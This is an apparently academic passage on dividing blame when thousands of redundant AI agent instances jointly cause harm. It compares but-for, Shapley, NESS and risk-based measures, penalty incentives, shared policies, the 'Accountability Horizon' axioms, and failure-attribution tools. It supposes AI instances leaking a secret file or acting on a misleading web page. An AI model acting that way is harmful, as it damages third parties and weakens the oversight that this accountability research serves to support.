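Thompson reached a similar idea, which he calls design responsibility, from the practical side. When too many people contributed to a disaster for any of them to be blamed, he asks who could have changed the organization's structure and failed to do so. Asking this only about the past often raises the same problem, because many people shape an organization's structure over many years. The people who knew about a defect may also not have been the people with the power to fix it. Thompson therefore proposes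 appointing particular people to watch for structural defects and to correct them or recommend changes. If they neglect this task, it will be clear whom to blame for the next failure, even if many others contributed to it.

Thompson criticizes the commission that investigated the attacks of September 11, 2001, for making this harder. It deliberately avoided blaming individuals and attributed the government's failure largely to general causes, such as a lack of imagination. The commission reported that agencies had not shared information but often did not identify who should have shared it, so reformers could not tell which offices to redesign. Thompson wanted individuals named mainly to guide these reforms, not to punish them.

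His requirements for overseers correspond to the two excuses in his second criterion. Overseers must be independent, so that they do not act under pressure, and well informed, so that they do not act in ignorance. These requirements can conflict, because overseers often learn about an organization's problems from friends who work there, and may come to depend on the people they are supposed to watch.

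## The measures applied to thousands of redundant AI instances

Thompson's overseers would answer for defects in an organization's structure. An organization that runs AI agents also has to decide how to penalize the agents' own acts, for instance by reducing the reward an agent gets in training. One natural penalty, based on each agent's marginal impact, can be zero for every agent however much harm they do together. Marginal impact is the harm that occurred minus the harm that would have occurred without that agent's act. If all 10,000 instances publish the same secret file, each one's marginal impact is zero, because the other 9,999 publish it anyway.

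*Mitigating Side Effects in Multi-Agent Systems Using Blame Assignment* (2024) proposes a training method that runs into this problem. When the side effects of a group's behavior exceed a set tolerance, an algorithm divides a joint penalty among the agents. Each agent's blame depends on the gap between the current penalty and the lowest penalty that agent could have achieved. No redundant instance could have lowered the penalty, so every gap is zero. The algorithm rescales the gaps before dividing the penalty, so it may still penalize the instances, but this would be a result of the rescaling and not of any difference an instance made.

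The roughly 10,000 agents that solved the Navier–Stokes problem in September 2026 all ran on a single internal model, which OpenAI replaced partway through with a further-trained version. A flaw in a shared model can be present in every agent at once, so thousands of agents could do the same harmful thing.

### The values side by side

Each value in the table is for one instance, in a case where all 10,000 instances act at the same moment, none sees what the others do, and the outcome occurs.

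| Measure | Any one enough (T = 1) | Majority needed (T = 5,001) | All needed (T = 10,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| But-for test | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Degree of responsibility | 1/10,000 | 1/5,000 | 1 |
| Degree of blame, others certain to act | 1/10,000 | 1/5,000 | 1 |
| Degree of blame, even odds for each other instance | 0.0002 | about 0.036 | practically 0 |
| Strict causation and raised guaranteed likelihood | 1 | 0 | 0 |
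| Raised worst-case likelihood | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Risk taken and negligence | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| NESS share | 1/10,000 | 1/10,000 | 1/10,000 |
| Shapley share | 1/10,000 | 1/10,000 | 1/10,000 |
| Penrose–Banzhaf value before normalization | practically 0 | about 0.008 | practically 0 |
| Closeness to sufficiency (1/T) | 1 | 1/5,001 | 1/10,000 |

The same act can therefore get anything from 0 to 1, and no two thresholds produce the same ranking of the measures. The blame of 0.036 comes from averaging the degree of responsibility over the possible numbers j of other instances that act:

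Σ C(9,999, j)/2⁹⁹⁹⁹ × 1/(j − 4,999), for j from 5,000 to 9,999.

Near-ties contribute most of this sum. An instance that expects a close result gets about 180 times as much blame as one that knows everyone will act.

The figure in the Shapley row holds only if the instances could have avoided the outcome entirely. If a server had a 20 percent chance of failing whatever the instances did, Mu and Najib would divide only the remaining 0.8 among the instances, and each share would fall from 0.0001 to 0.00008.

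A measure used on a large population should have five properties. It should give a nonzero value to each agent that acted, and the values should add up to the whole outcome so that a court can divide a loss. The values should change when the amount of redundancy changes. An operator's value should stay the same however many copies anyone divides the same work among. Finally, the measure must be computable from available facts.

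| Measure | Nonzero | Sums to the whole | Responds to redundancy | Survives copying | Facts needed when acts are equal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| But-for test | Only without a surplus | No | Only to the first extra agent | Only for whole groups | Whether there was a surplus |
| Degree of responsibility | Yes | Only at T = 1 | Yes | No | The surplus |
| Degree of blame | Yes | No | Only as far as expected | No | What the instance expected |
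| Strict causation, guaranteed likelihood | Only at T = 1 | No | No | Only for whole groups | Whether one act was enough |
| Worst-case likelihood | Only without a surplus | No | Only to the first extra agent | Only for whole groups | Whether the others were enough |
| Risk taken, negligence | Yes | No | No | Yes | Whether the act could have mattered |
| NESS and Shapley shares | Yes | Yes | No | No | How many acted |
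| Penrose–Banzhaf value | Yes, but often negligible | No | Unevenly | No | The threshold and how many could act |
| Closeness to sufficiency | Yes | Only at T = 10,000 | No | No | The threshold |

No measure has all five properties. The shares have a fixed total but do not change with redundancy. The degree of responsibility does change with redundancy, but its total is not fixed. Only the risk measures give a single copy the same value as all of an operator's copies together when everyone acts, but their values for one outcome add up to 10,000.

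When the acts have different effects, the degree of responsibility and the shares are much harder to compute than they look in the last column. Mu and Najib show that a computer can check statements about the degrees of responsibility they define using memory that grows only polynomially with the size of the model, but the model can be enormous.

### Why complete shares become small

The shares are small because they are equal and sum to one, not because of the NESS or Shapley formula. With n identical agents, each gets 1/n. If m is the smallest share that counts as a serious degree of responsibility, every share is too small when n is greater than 1/m. For a minimum of 1 percent, that means more than 100 agents.

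Allowing unequal shares lets only a few instances have a large share. If r agents each have a share of at least m, their shares add up to at least r × m. The total cannot exceed one, so r is at most 1/m. A judge who wants every serious share to be at least 1 percent can therefore give one to no more than 100 of the 10,000 instances, and has to give the other 9,900 less, although they all did the same thing.

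So for a large enough population, a measure has to give up the fixed total, the equal treatment of identical agents, or the minimum. Heitzig and Hiller's risk measure has no fixed total. Blaming one instance as an example to the others treats identical agents unequally, and the NESS and Shapley shares fall below the minimum. The proof does not depend on the threshold, so the same conflict arises when every instance was indispensable.

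A small share of a large harm can still be substantial. If the outcome does 50 million dollars of damage, a 1/10,000 share is 5,000 dollars per instance, and an operator responsible for 1,000 of the instances owes 5 million. Whether a share is trivial depends on the size of the harm and the number of instances an operator is responsible for, so a minimum stated in dollars may be more useful than one stated as a fraction. A dollar minimum works less well for harms that have no natural unit. It is hard to say what 1/10,000 of the responsibility for a single death amounts to unless the law first converts the death into money or a penalty.

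### What the penalties would deter

Suppose that each instance earns its operator 1,000 dollars by acting, and that its penalty is its value under a measure times the 50 million dollars of damage. If all 10,000 act, they earn 10 million dollars in total, a fifth of the damage they do. The table shows what each instance would pay under each measure.

| Penalty based on | T = 1 | T = 5,001 | T = 10,000 |
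|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal impact | $0 | $0 | $50 million |
| Degree of responsibility | $5,000 | $10,000 | $50 million |
| NESS or Shapley share | $5,000 | $5,000 | $5,000 |
| Risk taken | $50 million | $50 million | $50 million |

The first case is T = 1, where any one act does all the damage. The marginal penalty deters an instance that expects to act alone, because it would owe the full 50 million dollars, but not one that expects all the others to act, because it would earn 1,000 dollars and owe nothing. It is therefore stable under this penalty for all instances to refrain or for all to act, and which outcome occurs depends on what the instances expect of each other.

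Dividing the penalty equally removes the harmful possibility. If j other instances act, an instance that joins them pays 50 million dollars divided by j + 1. This is always at least 5,000 dollars, so refraining is better whatever the others do. Penalties based on the degree of responsibility are the same at this threshold.

At T = 5,001, the best result for the operators is that exactly 5,000 instances act, earning 5 million dollars and doing no damage. Equal shares support this result because each of the 5,000 keeps its gain, while one more instance would cause the damage and owe about 10,000 dollars. If all 10,000 act, each can save 5,000 dollars in penalties by giving up 1,000 in earnings, so that outcome is not stable.

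Penalties based on Chockler and Halpern's degree of responsibility also deter the instances at this threshold, but if all 10,000 act, each owes 10,000 dollars, for a total of 100 million, twice the damage. A court that wants to compensate victims does not need the second 50 million, but the excess can help deter harm. Suppose that acting earns each instance 7,000 dollars instead of 1,000. Under equal shares, it is then stable for all of them to act, because each earns more than its penalty of 5,000. Their combined gain, minus the damage, is only 20 million dollars, compared with 35 million if 5,000 act. Penalties based on the degree of responsibility keep universal action from being stable, because each participant owes at least 10,000 once the damage occurs.

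The risk measure deters too much here. It charges an instance even if too few others act for any damage to occur, so it also prevents the 5,000 harmless acts. The marginal penalty and the degree charge too much in total at T = 10,000. If every instance acts, the penalties add up to 500 billion dollars for damage of 50 million. This is harmless if the penalties never have to be imposed, but not if one faulty model makes all the instances act.

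Equal shares stop deterring instances when there are too many of them. With T = 1 and 100,000 instances, each owes only 500 dollars if all of them act, so universal harm becomes stable again. But together the instances would earn 100 million dollars, which is more than the damage. Under equal shares, each instance weighs its own gain against an equal part of the damage, so when all gain the same amount, universal action is deterred exactly when the damage exceeds the total gain. Whether operators may harm other people as long as they earn more than the damage is a separate question, and the law often forbids it.

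These calculations also assume that each instance responds to its own penalty. In Mu and Najib's model, a 1/10,000 share of responsibility outweighs a gain of $1,000 only if the weight λ on responsibility exceeds $10 million. Instances that cannot choose separately do not each face this trade-off.

### When every copy runs the same policy

A policy in this sense is the rule that determines what an agent does in each situation. Suppose all 10,000 copies run one policy and face the same situation. To represent this in a structural causal model, add a variable P for the policy's choice and let

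Aᵢ = P for every instance i.

The equation for the outcome stays the same. Setting A₁ to 0 still leaves 9,999 acts, so no copy is decisive when T is 1 or 5,001. Setting P to 0 makes every act 0, so the sum falls from 10,000 to 0 and the outcome does not occur at any threshold. The policy passes the but-for test and has a degree of responsibility of 1, although no copy does when the number of acts exceeds T.

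The marginal penalty works again when it is applied to the policy. Switching from acting to refraining gives up 10 million dollars in earnings and avoids 50 million in damage, so a penalty equal to the difference in damage makes the switch worthwhile. A training method that compares whole policies would include this difference. One that changes a single copy's act and holds the others fixed would provide no incentive to refrain, even though the copies cannot act differently from one another.

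This also suggests looking at the people who chose, trained or deployed the policy. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* describes the agents in the Navier–Stokes project as autonomous but directed by OpenAI's mathematicians. If such a group did harm because of the model they shared, asking what would have happened without any one agent would be less useful than asking who could have given them all a different model. Several people might have been able to do so, in which case the problem of many hands would return, but with far fewer people involved.

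Copies of one policy need not all do the same thing. Language models usually choose their outputs partly at random, and different copies may have different instructions. In the mathematics project, OpenAI gave separate groups different versions of the problem and encouraged them to try different approaches. Let p be the probability with which the policy makes each copy act, and suppose the copies act independently. The outcome then has the probability

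Pr(at least T of n copies act) = Σ C(n, j) pʲ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ʲ, for j from T to n.

If any one act is enough to cause the outcome, 10,000 copies of a policy that misbehaves once in a thousand times will cause it with a probability of 99.995 percent. Lowering that probability to 1 percent requires a policy that misbehaves about once in a million times. If the outcome takes a majority, raising each copy's probability of misbehaving from 49 to 51 percent, a change that would be barely noticeable in one copy, raises the probability of the outcome from about 2 to 98 percent.

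In the incentive example with T = 5,001, the copies can approach the best result by acting at random, without anyone having to tell them apart. If each acts with a probability of 48 percent, they earn $4.8 million on average, and the chance of damage is about 3 in 100,000. This calculation depends heavily on the copies acting independently. Copies that read the same misleading web page may all act together, and the chance of damage then becomes the chance that they read the page.

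Overdetermination can also reappear between policies. Suppose one company's policy runs 6,000 of the copies and a rival's runs the other 4,000. If any one copy's act is enough for the outcome, neither policy is decisive, and each has a degree of responsibility of 1/2. If the outcome takes a majority, only the larger policy is decisive, and if it takes all the copies, both are. Treating a policy as the agent therefore fully solves the problem only when one policy controls enough of the copies to be decisive.

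### Four axioms for accountability

Tibebu and Shemtaga (2026), in *The Accountability Horizon*, argue that no way of assigning responsibility to individuals can work once AI agents become sufficiently autonomous. They study groups of people and AI agents that influence one another, and let ρᵢ be agent i's share of the responsibility for some type of outcome. They propose four axioms:

- Attributability: an agent can have a positive share only if its act had a nonzero causal effect. The effect is the difference between the outcome's probability given the act and its probability given an alternative act.
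- Foreseeability Bound: an agent's share cannot exceed κᵢ, the probability of the outcome given the agent's act and what the agent knew.
- Non-Vacuity: at least one agent has a share of at least τ, a minimum that the legal or regulatory regime sets.
- Completeness: the shares add up to 1.

Non-Vacuity and Completeness can conflict on their own if identical agents must have equal shares. Tibebu and Shemtaga give the example of 100 agents with a share of 0.01 each, which violates Non-Vacuity for any τ above 0.01. Their theorem concerns a different conflict, between foreseeability and completeness, in loops where people and AI agents respond to each other.

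Two kinds of autonomy enter the theorem. Executive autonomy is the probability that an agent does something its human supervisor would not have approved, and epistemic autonomy is the extent to which its beliefs are independent of the supervisor's. Let Λ be the smallest product of the two among the AI agents in such loops. Tibebu and Shemtaga hold that no member of the loop can foresee the outcome with a probability above 1 − Λ, because each has to predict what the others will do. If the smallest loop has c members and only they affect the outcome, their shares can add up to at most

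c × (1 − Λ).

The shares of responsibility must add up to less than 1 if Λ exceeds 1 − 1/c, which makes Completeness impossible. This threshold is called the Accountability Horizon. For a loop of one physician and two AI models, it is 2/3, and Λ in the medical example is only 0.175. A hypothetical group of trading agents comes closer, at 0.621. If Λ rises to 0.7, the shares can add up to at most 0.9, so at least a tenth of the responsibility belongs to nobody.

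However, the limit on foreseeability does not always hold. If any member of the loop can cause the outcome alone, a member who acts can be certain of the outcome, so its κ is 1 however unpredictable the others are. The others' unpredictability makes the outcome harder to foresee only if the outcome depends on what they do.

Low autonomy also does not guarantee that the shares can add up to 1. If each of three members saw a 10 percent chance of the outcome, their shares could total at most 0.3, even if the AI agents had no autonomy. Tibebu and Shemtaga exclude such cases by requiring the foreseeability values to add up to at least 1. They cite the NESS test as the reason, but that test concerns which acts were causes, not how likely an outcome seemed. Their simulations of 3,000 random groups agree perfectly with the theorem, but this agreement cannot confirm it because the simulations calculate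 the missing responsibility from the theorem's own formula.

Redundancy creates a simpler problem, which involves no loop and no autonomy. Suppose 10,000 instances are all certain to act. Whether the outcome requires one act or 5,001, changing a single act leaves its probability at 1, so each instance's causal effect is 0. Attributability then requires every share of responsibility to be 0, but Completeness requires the shares to add up to 1, so no assignment satisfies both axioms. Yet Tibebu and Shemtaga say that systems without loops between people and AI remain governable at any level of autonomy.

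The theorem avoids this contradiction by assuming faithfulness, which means that an agent can foresee an outcome with a nonzero probability if and only if its act has a nonzero effect. A redundant instance violates this assumption because it can foresee the outcome with certainty but has no effect on it. The assumption therefore excludes cases in which many agents do more than enough to cause the outcome.

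Attributability is also extremely sensitive to small uncertainties. If T is 1 and each of the other 9,999 instances has an independent chance of 1 in 1,000 of not acting, one instance's effect is the probability that none of the others act, which is 10⁻²⁹⁹⁹⁷. The axiom requires only that the effect not be zero, so the instance may now have any share of the responsibility, up to all of it. It is hard to believe that a possibility nobody could ever detect makes the difference between no responsibility and full responsibility.

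The axiom's formula is a probabilistic version of the but-for test, although Tibebu and Shemtaga cite the NESS test as a source for it. Every redundant act passes the NESS test, so using that test instead would remove the contradiction. Equal shares of 1/10,000 would then satisfy Attributability, Foreseeability and Completeness. They would also satisfy Non-Vacuity if τ were no higher than 1/10,000, so the only remaining conflict would be the one that affects any large population.

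Tibebu and Shemtaga consider a more drastic change, which they associate with Ubuntu and Confucian ethics. They weaken the axiom to require only that the group as a whole affect the outcome, and their impossibility result no longer holds. This also solves the problem of redundancy, because 10,000 instances together are clearly decisive. But by itself, the weaker axiom would let a judge assign a share of responsibility to a member who did nothing, which the NESS test would not allow. Tibebu and Shemtaga also suggest assigning responsibility to coalitions, possibly with the Shapley value, and leave the details to later work.

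### Tracing failures in deployed systems

Engineers already need to attribute failures when several AI agents work on one task. Most of their methods are meant to guide repairs rather than assign blame, but they face the same difficulties with redundant causes. *DCFA* (2026) defines failure attribution as identifying the earliest actions whose correction could reverse a failure, and calls these decisive errors. This is a but-for test that selects the earliest actions that pass. If two agents independently give a third the same false figure, correcting only one report may not prevent the failure. A search for a single decisive action would then miss both reports, unless it also considered correcting them together.

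*Causal Agent Replay* (2026) describes software that tests whether a step in an agent's run caused the outcome. It represents the run as a structural causal model, resamples the step from the same policy, and measures how the distribution of outcomes shifts. For a redundant step, the shift is zero. If the policy would nearly always take the same action, resampling also reveals little about what a different action would have done. The software can therefore also estimate Shapley values for steps that interact. The paper reports tests on artificial failures with known causes, which are useful for checking the method but easier to explain than failures with unknown structure.

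Estimating shares this way for 10,000 instances could take about 14 million reruns. Each random order of the instances gives credit only to the one that completes a sufficient group. To estimate a share of 1/10,000 with a typical error of 10 percent, an engineer needs about a million random orders, so that each instance gets credit about a hundred times. If extra acts can never prevent the outcome, the engineer can find the completing instance in each order with about 14 reruns, by repeatedly halving the range to search. Identical instances need no reruns, because by symmetry their shares are equal.

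Working out the causal structure may be the larger difficulty. According to the survey *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (2026), one line of research supplies the theory of causal attribution, while another tries to recover causal relationships from records of real runs. One framework in the survey uses Shapley values to find the responsible agents and a separate search for causal relationships to find the critical steps. A log that shows only who sent each request is not enough to distinguish overdetermination from preemption, because the distinction depends on whether each request took effect.

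*From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs* (2026) tries to recover this structure by turning a log into a hierarchical graph of causes. A language model first checks whether an error arose where it appeared. If not, it examines whether the planning or the execution went wrong in a repeated cycle, and it can also trace corrupted data to its source. Finding the source is especially valuable when many instances fail alike. If all 10,000 instances relied on the same corrupted file, the file was decisive even though no single instance's mistake was. A shared policy can be decisive in the same way.

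These measures all depend on adequate records. *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* (Solozobov, 2026) compares four kinds of automated decision system by whether they can supply six types of evidence, including the context of a decision, the logic behind it and any human override. Systems that follow explicit rules supply five of the six because of how they are built, while systems of AI agents fully supply none, because decisions and their records are scattered across many agents. The comparison is based on an analysis of how such systems work, not on measurements of real ones. Solozobov also proposes extensions that would fill some of the gaps.

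The records are hardest to collect when the agents belong to different organizations. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) distinguish settings where one organization governs all the agents, where several organizations operate under agreed rules, and where agents meet on the open internet with no central authority. When one organization governs all the agents, it can log every act and count its own instances. With several organizations, failures can arise from interactions that no single organization's controls cover, and on the open internet they can involve whole populations of agents.

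Calculating an equal share requires knowing how many agents acted, and calculating the degree of responsibility requires knowing how many more acted than the outcome needed. On the open internet, both numbers may be unknown. The risk measure depends only on whether an operator's agent could have been decisive as far as the operator could tell, so an investigator can often apply it using that operator's records alone. Those records may be enough to decide whether the operator should have stopped its agents, even when nobody can calculate what share of the damage it should pay for.
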